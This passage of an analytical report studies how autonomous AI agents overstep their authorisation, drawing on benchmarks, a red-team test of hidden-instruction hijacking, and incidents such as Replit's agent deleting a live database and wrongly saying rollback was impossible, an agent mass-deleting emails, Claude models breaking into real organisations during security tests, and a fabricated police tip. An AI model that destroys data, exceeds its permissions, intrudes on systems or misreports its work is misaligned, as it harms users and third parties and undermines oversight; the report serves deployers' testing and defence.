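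According to Vorwerck, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The two figures cover different groups of users, but if both are roughly right, a ninefold increase in uninterrupted work came with a modest increase in output. In that case, approval prompts were not the main limit on what developers delivered. Developers still had to decide what to build and review the results. A company that used the length of its agents' runs to forecast its gains would greatly overestimate them.

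Employers can also bring unused capability into use by requiring or encouraging staff to use it. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. It later made auto mode the default for everyone, which shows that a single management decision can change hundreds of people's settings at once. Nothing in Garner's account suggests that a rival prompted these steps.

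The pressure is easier to see among the vendors. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had its own automatic review mode by July, and Anthropic compared it with Claude's auto mode in its August announcement. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to try to hijack both companies' agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode. OpenAI released a new version of its review mode before Anthropic published the results, so the difference may have changed.

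The classifier contributed little to that result, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same Claude models with permission checks turned off. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Even with no failures in those 72 scenarios, the true failure rate on new ones could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

This kind of comparison gives vendors a reason to make autonomous agents safer as well as release them sooner. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, which removed a small reason to avoid auto mode. In October it opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works proactively. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse were already competing as personal agents. The timing is consistent with a race but doesn't prove one, because a company may have planned a product long before its rivals announced theirs.

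An ordinary agent can't use its spare capability until someone gives it a task, but a proactive agent can start work without a request. A deployer's forecast for proactive agents therefore has to account for the possibility that the number of tasks could grow even if employees' habits don't change.

### Releases can go backwards

Companies sometimes take autonomy away from agents or abandon plans to grant it. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of agent-using companies that allowed or planned unreviewed production changes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb reports that the August figure includes about 32% that already allowed such changes for particular low-risk uses and another 24% that were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, an increase Plumb reports as statistically significant.

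The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies that deploy autonomous agents. With a sample that size, the 56% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 19-point fall is well outside that margin, although the July figure also has a sampling error.

A change in who answered doesn't fully explain the fall either. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Both surveys relied on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they may not represent companies in general. Some of the fall may come from companies that dropped a plan without withdrawing any existing permission.

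Failures may have contributed to the caution. Among respondents whose companies test agents before deployment, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. The survey doesn't show whether those companies were the ones that tightened their rules, but it suggests that many companies have reason to distrust their own tests. That distrust would slow a release even if the agents improved.

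Security concerns also slow the use of agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a report by the IT services company Infosys and HfS Research on 500 large companies. Almost 60% of the companies said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The report concludes that containment, rather than capability, is the current limit. If so, these companies could expand their agents' work quickly once they solve a few security problems, but that is likely to take a long time.

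A vendor can reverse a release much faster. Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its own servers, and new sessions then start with manual approval. It also suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored access on 1 July. A company that had given work to that model would have suddenly lost and later regained the capability. In the meantime, its staff might have stopped using the agent for that work, or they might have moved the work to a weaker model with the same permissions, which could create over-delegation.

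### Forecasting a release in one company

A deployer can begin by identifying the single setting, update or competitor's move that would change the most sessions at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a week. Its logs show that 250 coding sessions start with checks turned off, 300 require approval but have broad allow-rules, and 350 require approval for nearly every command. The other 100 are office tasks that start with manual approval.

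If the vendor makes automatic review the default for coding, up to 650 sessions change at once. In the 350 with frequent prompts, automatic review replaces a human reviewer who may not have been paying attention. In the 300 with broad rules, it checks commands that nobody was reviewing. The 250 without checks may not change if their users keep their own settings. A similar update to the office app affects only 100 sessions, but it could matter more if those agents can send messages to customers. The company should estimate the harm from each change as well as the number of sessions it affects.

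The next step is to find out who can make each change and how much warning the company would get. Team customers had a week's notice of Claude Code's new default. Vonk reports that enterprise administrators get at least 30 days' notice of changes to the merged app. An employee who writes a broad rule or installs an outside agent may give no notice. Administrators can set a default for the whole organisation, but employees can still switch to auto mode unless administrators disable it.

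Even a company-wide rule may not bind every developer. In Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes firm bans from rules that allow exceptions, and a developer's own settings can override some of the latter. An administrator who forecasts from the company's settings alone could miss exceptions that employees have added.

The company can forecast gradual change from its own records. If the share of sessions with broad rules has risen by one percentage point a week since spring, it can expect a rise of about another 13 points in the next quarter if the trend continues. It should also check how teams responded to past failures. A team that restored its limits afterwards was probably acting on trust, while a team that kept approving everything may have stopped reading the prompts.

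Competition is harder to predict from logs, so managers may have to ask themselves what they would do if a rival announced a 25% gain in output. If they would remove approval rules the same week, the company should test its agents without those rules now, on copies of its systems. Otherwise the first test may happen on live systems, under pressure to match the rival.

Finally, the company should work out how quickly it could undo each change. It can reverse an administrator-controlled setting within hours, and the vendor may be able to do the same from its servers. The company and the vendor may both be unable to stop an outside agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop with their own passwords, so the company should treat that agent's autonomy as already released.

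## Testing whether an agent stays within its instructions

An agent can finish a job perfectly and still do something its user never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a handful of promotional emails. The user has lost nothing important, and the run would pass a test that scored only the list. The same behavior could do real damage if the agent misjudged which emails matter.

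A high success rate doesn't justify autonomy by itself, because it doesn't show what else the agent did while completing the tasks. This matters most where effective permission is wider than authorised autonomy. For example, the coding agent has the password to the customer database, so only its instructions keep it out.

### Overstepping, failing to ask and asking too much

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a program to a new software library. If the agent also rewrites settings unrelated to the move, it takes an *out-of-scope action*. *Under-escalation* means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking first. For example, the move might require deleting an old table of customer records, which the developer would want to approve even though it is part of the job. *Over-escalation* means asking when the agent should have acted, for example asking whether it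 may run the tests it was told to run.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes an agent asking for a missing fact from one asking for permission. An agent that finds two files with the same name needs to know which one the user means, while an agent about to delete a file permanently needs consent.

Better judgement of its own accuracy would help an agent only with the first kind of question, because an agent can be certain which file the user means and still have no permission to delete it. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent hands a decision to a person when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. Some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, so the same threshold makes one model ask too rarely and another too often.

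An agent that fails to hand a job back can also end up overstepping its instructions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on repairs where they run into a fault in their environment. It counts agents that carry on after they have enough evidence that they are stuck, and agents that give up while a valid repair is still possible. Some of the agents that carry on resort to unsafe requests.

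### The October 2026 authorisation benchmark

Zhang, Li and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions. The cases came from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they wrote an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the results that would complete it, and the specific actions that would exceed it. In one case, the user wants an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but has not authorised it to post there. An agent that posts a reply breaks the contract, even if it then completes the task by reporting the right fix.

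The researchers then turned each case into a working task with simulated services and files. The agent can always finish by a permitted route, and nothing blocks the forbidden one. A simulated user answers questions and refuses anything outside the contract, but only when the agent contacts it. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the pressure on the agent or the harm that overstepping would cause. The tasks cover ten areas of life and work, including finance, healthcare and travel.

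The tasks apply 14 kinds of pressure. Five come from the user's own instructions or settings:

- a request that leaves its limits vague
- a phrase with two plausible meanings
- an old instruction that no longer applies
- goals that conflict
- permissions that conflict

Seven are ordinary features of the agent's surroundings:

- material left over from another session
- more input than the agent can keep track of
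- a tempting item next to the assigned one
- a permitted route that takes more steps than the shortcut
- software that has changed since its documentation was written
- a shift in unwritten social norms
- someone without authority who makes overstepping sound reasonable

The other two are malicious. One includes planted text with instructions to take a forbidden action, and the other includes a forged document that makes the agent's authority look wider than it is.

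Zhang and colleagues tested four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI judge read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had overstepped. A person labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with the judge on 97. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

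| Model | Overstepped | At low effort | At high effort | Completed the task | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% | 30% |

Agents exceeded their scope in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the same as the overall rate. Task completion and staying in scope were also uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

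On 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%), perhaps because developers have trained models to resist planted commands. A company that tests its agents only against attackers would miss the more common cause of overstepping. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

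Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. In 313 runs the agent both asked and overstepped, and in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overstepped. In about 2,030 runs the agent asked while it was still within its authority, and it went on to overstep in 99 of them, or 5%. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The user was also simulated, so the results don't account for real users getting tired of answering questions.

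SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports this study's 19.2% figure, attributing it to researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. The article rightly warns that the rate applies to situations known to lead agents to overstep. Zhang and colleagues are less careful when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed what the user authorised. Every original task came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, so the rate on ordinary work is probably much lower.

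*SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar figure for coding agents, which overstepped on 19.51% of harmless tasks. The match is probably a coincidence, because its scenarios were also designed to bring out the behaviour, and the choice of scenario can greatly change the result. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found rates from 1% to 94%, depending on the model and the situation.

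### What complaints can and cannot measure

Reports from users come from real work, but they cover only the cases people chose to post. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding or AI agents, between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier found 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. In 7.5% of these accounts, the agent did more than the user had authorized (unsanctioned scope expansion). In 4.2% it failed to check with the user when it should have (under-escalation), and in 1.2% it checked when it didn't need to (over-escalation).

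These figures are shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without a complaint. The 7.5% therefore doesn't mean that agents exceed their scope in 7.5% of tasks. It could also fall because users complained more about something else, even if agents overstepped just as often.

The shares of complaints don't show which failure is more common. Suppose agents do 100,000 tasks, overstepping in 1,000 and asking needless questions in 10,000. If users post complaints about one in 20 cases of overstepping and one in 1,000 cases of needless questions, there will be 50 complaints about overstepping and ten about needless questions, although needless questions were ten times as common.

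Mittal and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a survey of 73 experienced users. Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit accounts, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Exposure of private information made up 2.5%, but only one of the 14 people asked had experienced it. Across all 23 types of failure, the ranking on Reddit did not correlate with what people had experienced.

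Both escalation errors are probably underreported. The participants rated under-escalation as serious but hard to notice, and people can't report a step they never saw. They rated over-escalation as one of the mildest failures, so few people would bother to post about it. The study is a good guide to which failures a deployer should test for, but it can't show how often they occur.

### What outcome scores miss

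A deployer's own test can also miss most violations if it checks only the final result. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks whose stated goal they could reach only by breaking the client's rules. Any success was therefore a violation, and 227 runs succeeded. An AI judge that read the full records found another 331 runs in which the agent broke the rules but never handed in the result. Checking only outcomes would have missed these runs, which were 59% of the 558 violating runs.

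The judge was somewhat too strict. In a blind check, a human expert agreed with the judge on 36 of 50 runs it had flagged, which suggests that about 240 of the 331 were real violations. Outcome scoring would still have missed about half of the total.

### Whether newer models stay in scope better

Some newer models are much better at staying within their instructions. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two newer Claude models interfered with another agent's work in none of 100 runs, while earlier models did so in about nine out of ten. In ScopeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81% of the unrestricted tasks, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also stayed within the rules far more often, in 70% of runs compared with 34%. However, the model that obeyed the rules most often, in 87% of runs, completed only 12% of the unrestricted tasks, so its good record may be partly due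 to failing before it reached a point where it could break them.

Other results go the opposite way. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tools agents used on requests involving private data with the minimum each request needed. DeepSeek-v3 used 1.18 times the minimum, and the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro used 2.39 times. The older model also left out more of the tools it needed, so some of its apparent restraint was poor performance. Human reviewers judged 71.2% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

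More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more.

A single ranking of models can also be misleading, because models overstep in different situations. Of the three recent models that Lim and Neo tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a file's protection, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked questions. When the project's written instructions explicitly prohibited getting around the protection, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did.

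The harness may matter more than the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 harmless tasks. The model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with the permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing. In AuthorizationBench, however, the average rates for all three harnesses, including OpenHands, were between 18% and 20%. A harness probably makes a large difference only when it changes how often the agent has to stop. A deployer should therefore test the model with the harness and settings its staff will use.

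### A scope test for one deployment

The test starts from the deployer's written record of what the agent was authorised to do. The contract from AuthorizationBench is a good model for that record, with an added list of the steps the agent must ask about before taking. The record should rule out whole courses of action as well as single commands. An instruction to do nothing that requires customer data, for example, is harder to misread than a refusal to let the agent open one file. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's permission requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

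Agents stay within their instructions much better when those instructions are precise. In OverAct, agents used almost no unnecessary tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times the minimum when they were vague. Qu and colleagues ran 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except for a paragraph setting out the agent's limits. With one model in Claude Code, removing that paragraph raised the overstepping rate from zero to 17.1%. A test should therefore use the wording that staff actually use, because a test that spells out limits missing from everyday requests will understate how often the agent oversteps.

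The tasks should make overstepping useful, because if an agent has nothing to gain from it, a pass reveals little about whether the agent stays within its instructions. The company can take recent jobs, add a forbidden shortcut and make sure the permitted route still works. The tests should run on isolated copies of the company's systems with invented data. To check that a task is informative, Qu and colleagues compare a scripted cautious run with a scripted reckless one, and keep the task only if the reckless run breaks more rules.

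Tests should also be realistic, because a model may behave unusually well when a scenario looks like a test. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions off partway and had an AI model play the user from there. An AI judge then compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as the real one 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions 43% of the time and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. A company with session logs already has the material for this method.

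Some tasks should come in pairs that differ in one important respect, such as whether the agent can undo a deletion. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that chose its responses from keywords, and those responses matched human reviewers' more often than eight of ten models' did. But the rule gave the two tasks different responses in only 9 of 48 such pairs. An agent that has learned to ask whenever it sees the word "delete" could also do well on a test without such pairs.

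In a test, the agent has to carry out tasks with its tools, because how it judges a proposed action is a poor guide to what it does. All ten models Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when acting.

Someone then has to judge each run in full, even if the agent never finished the job. A forbidden attempt should count as a violation even if an error stopped it, since the error may not occur next time. An AI judge can read the records, but a person should check a random sample of both the runs it flagged and the runs it cleared.

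An agent that will do the same job repeatedly should be tested on it several times. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times each, 75.7% of single runs completed the task within scope, but all three runs did so in only 63.6% of the sets. If the failures had been spread randomly across runs, only about 43% of the sets would have had none. The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so a company may be able to identify the jobs on which its agent regularly oversteps and keep requiring approval for those.

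Tests of escalation should separately count how often an agent acts when it should hold back and how often it holds back when it should act. In DelegationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where human reviewers would have held back, and held back in 19% of the cases where they would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rates were 20% and 29%. Which model is preferable depends on how serious each kind of error is, as a made-up example shows. Two agents each take 1,000 steps and should ask a question at 50 of them.

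| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to ask | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Asked needlessly | 19 of 950 | 285 of 950 |
| Total errors | 29 | 286 |
| Cost if a missed question costs $20 | $238 | $590 |
| Cost if a missed question costs $500 | $5,038 | $1,070 |

Each needless question costs $2 of someone's time. Agent A makes a tenth as many errors as agent B, but agent B is cheaper if each missed question costs more than about $59. This assumes that people read the questions. Agent B asks 334, compared with 59 from agent A, so approval fatigue could remove much of agent B's advantage.

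Finally, the company has to adjust the overstepping rate for how often real jobs contain a similar temptation. If the agent oversteps in 10% of the test tasks and one real job in 20 contains such a temptation, the company should expect overstepping in about 0.5% of jobs, or five a week if it runs 1,000 jobs a week. If the agent never overstepped in 59 different test tasks, the company could conclude, as in the capability trial, that the rate on such tasks is below 5%. With the same share of tempting jobs, the agent would then overstep in fewer than one job in 400.

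## Tracing incidents to the gap that caused them

Tests on copies of real systems can estimate how often an agent will overstep, but not how long real damage would go unnoticed or whether anyone could repair it. Real incidents provide some of that evidence if someone works out what went wrong. Headlines rarely identify the cause. For example, LatestLY reported that the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, had gone "rogue", which could describe either an incompetent agent or a competent one with access it should never have had.

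Six questions help to tell such cases apart:

1. What did the deployer mean to let the agent do?
2. What did the agent's settings, credentials and network access let it do?
3. What did the agent do, according to its logs?
4. Did it lack the skill for the work, or did it do something nobody had authorised?
5. How long did people take to notice, and then to stop it?
6. Could anyone undo the harm?

An instruction in a prompt shows what the deployer authorised, but it changes the effective permission only if software enforces it.

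Whether the agent lacked skill matters because the remedies differ. A better model may fix a lack of skill, but if the agent skilfully did something unauthorised, a better model may just do the same thing faster.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, and when he returned, the data was gone. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

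During the freeze the agent had no authority to change anything, but its effective permission still covered the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should "never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit was also developing a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. Software would then enforce the restraint that Lemkin had requested in his instructions.

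The agent then made a different kind of mistake, a simple failure of reliability. It told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he later posted that "the rollback did work". This mistake could have harmed him more than the deletion did, because if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Why the agent deleted the data is less clear. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". But a model writes such an explanation because a user asks for one, and it may not match what led to the command. The agent may have ignored the freeze, or it may have misjudged what its command would do. In the second case, the deletion would be partly a failure of skill.

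### Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she also told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue had authorised the agent only to make suggestions, but its access to her account also let it delete emails. Goldman (2026) reports that the workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox, though Yue still called the episode a "rookie mistake".

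Windows Central attributes the deletion to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness compresses earlier material to make room, and here the compression lost Yue's instruction. Weeks of testing hadn't revealed the problem, probably because the test inbox was smaller than her real one. The tests had shown that the agent could sort email, but not that it would still have its instructions after reading a large number of messages.

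So the agent overstepped because its harness was unreliable. A model with better judgement about email could have done the same thing in the same harness.

Yue noticed almost at once, and the chat that Willison (2026) reproduces shows her asking the agent what it is doing while it is still running commands. Stopping it took longer. Her messages from the phone had no effect, so she had to run to the computer and end the processes there. According to the agent's label, one command was meant to "trash" everything before a certain date that wasn't on a keep list. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered some of them.

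### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration in test environments run with a partner company, Irregular, gave the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The models ran without the safeguards used in released versions because the tests were meant to measure what they could do without them.

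Anthropic's authorisation was unclear even in writing. The models' prompts included instructions to attack but did not specify which systems were in scope. In effect, the models had wider permission than anyone intended, and neither company knew it.

The models did not lack skill, although they used only basic techniques. They also kept going for a long time, with each run lasting between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. What they did differed:

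- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so that it was available.
- An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

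After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found the July cases. The earliest of these cases dated from April, and the January incident went unnoticed until August. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A company can replace stolen passwords after such an intrusion, but it can't undo the exposure of data that an outsider has already read.

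In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Accepting the Replit agent's claim that it panicked would be the same mistake.

By then, Anthropic had rerun parts of the sessions with edited evidence. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop looked partly lucky, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified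 continuing. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute helps separate the two causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration can't explain these actions. Internet access alone doesn't explain them either, since the model took no such actions in the other 34 runs under the same settings.

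Of the four cases in this section, the Anthropic tests most resemble a sudden release of unused capability. The models could already break into real systems, but safeguards and isolation normally kept them from doing so. When both were missing, the models used the ability. This is the mechanism that people who fear overhangs have in mind, although the case was not strictly an overhang because withholding the ability was the right decision. The harm required excess permission as well as unused capability, since a much weaker model with the same open connection would probably have failed, and the same models in a sealed environment would have harmed nobody.

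### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the site gave no description.

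Whether the model broke its instructions depends on whether a false police tip counts as destructive. Most people would think it does, or that the instructions didn't need to spell out a ban on inventing murder witnesses. The model handled the form without trouble but lacked the judgement to see that this page was unsuitable for practice.

The model's permissions also differed from those in the security tests. Anthropic meant the model to act on live websites, so its authorised autonomy nearly matched its effective permission, and both exceeded what it could do reliably. This is the simplest form of over-delegation, and it did not require advanced capability.

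Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, who called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so there was little to undo. This was luck, because nobody had designed the test to rely on the spam filter. A tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to someone who lived nearby.

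Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other unintended actions and rates them all as much less severe than the security incidents. That rating seems right for the harm done. But detection was slow in both cases, and a more harmful form submission could have stayed hidden just as long.

### What the answers have in common

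In each case, the deployer relied on instructions or statements in place of a technical limit, and these did not change what the agent could do. Lemkin ordered a freeze, Yue asked the agent to wait, and Anthropic told one model that it had no internet access and told another not to submit anything destructive.

Narrower permissions would have prevented all four incidents, but that isn't very informative, because an agent with no permissions can't harm anyone. A more useful test is whether the agent could have done its authorised work with less access.

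| Incident | Time before anyone noticed | Could the agent have worked with less access? | Would a more skilled agent have done less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's database | Until Lemkin returned to the project | Yes, because a freeze requires no changes | Unclear, because the cause is unknown |
| Yue's email | Probably minutes | Yes, because suggestions need only read access | Only if the harness had kept her instruction |
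| Anthropic's security tests | Up to about seven months | Yes, because the targets were meant to be simulated | No, it might have done more |
| False police tip | 72 days | Only in part, because some useful web tasks involve forms | Probably, if its judgement had also been better |

In the first three rows, the extra access added risk without any benefit. The police tip is a harder case because a ban on forms would have prevented it but also limited what Anthropic learned about how the model handles ordinary websites.

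The last column gives a reason not to wait for better models. Better models might well have avoided the false tip, and they may handle long email sessions better. But in the security tests, a more skilled model with no more restraint could have committed more break-ins.

### Whether the four are typical

Four well-known incidents may well be unusual, so a larger set is useful for comparison. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public repositories. The researchers read the reports behind the incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, several of which could apply to one incident. They coded autonomy as low when a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents), and as high when the agent proceeded on its own between the times a person was involved (242 incidents). The percentages below are calculated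 from their counts for seven of the 12 kinds of failure.

| Failure | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did more, or reached further, than the user had delegated | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 25% | 16% |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 10% | 15% |
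| Authority granted for one purpose spread to other activities | 4% | 12% |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 5% | 8% |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 6% | 7% |

The most common failure in the high-autonomy group is an agent going beyond what the user delegated, and all four incidents broadly fit that description. Wang and colleagues use the Replit case as an example of a user unable to constrain an agent, and Yue's as an example of a failed attempt to stop one. By their definitions, the security tests and the police tip would also count as errors that nobody noticed in time. Both became public after the researchers collected their data on 17 June. They might not have qualified anyway, because the study covers deployed agents and these were a developer's own tests.

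The four incidents are less typical in their speed and in how much of the damage people could repair. The two columns differ most in failures that people saw but had no time to stop, and none of the four is a clear example. A clear example is the coding agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used a credential that someone had issued for managing web domains, but which also carried authority over the live data. In another case, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Someone who knew only about Lemkin's restored data and the tip in the spam folder would be too optimistic about undoing an agent's mistakes.

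In another case in the set, the agent inherited its excess permission from a person. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took on an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, a problem that a review of the rule alone would not have found. The agent deleted and recreated an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

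From cases like these, Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. The four incidents support this, but the choice of model matters too. When Anthropic recreated parts of the security incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one scenario. Two newer models still behaved in these ways about 30% of the time.

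### What incident records leave out

Incident records can be wrong about basic facts. The OECD's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), partly written by an AI system, lists "permanent data loss" as an outcome, although Lemkin recovered his data. Wang and colleagues describe Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a command that sent mail to the trash. First-hand accounts are therefore a better source for a deployer who wants to know whether people can usually undo an agent's mistakes.

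Most of the diagnostic's questions are also hard to answer from the repositories. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed or whether anyone could reverse the outcome. The researchers had to work out the level of autonomy from the underlying reports. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not picked out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or one for every three the study included.

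Many failures never reach a repository. Wang and colleagues note that the public record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, while failures that companies catch internally rarely appear. The security tests and the police tip are public because Anthropic searched its own logs and published what it found. A company that kept no logs would have had nothing to report, so ranking developers by number of incidents could make those that search hardest for failures look worse.

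Turning counts into rates solves this only if the rates cover comparable work. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the UK institute found nine in 43. All of the institute's runs had internet access by design. Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought a model could have obtained access, whether or not the model did, so the two rates are weak evidence of which set-up was safer.

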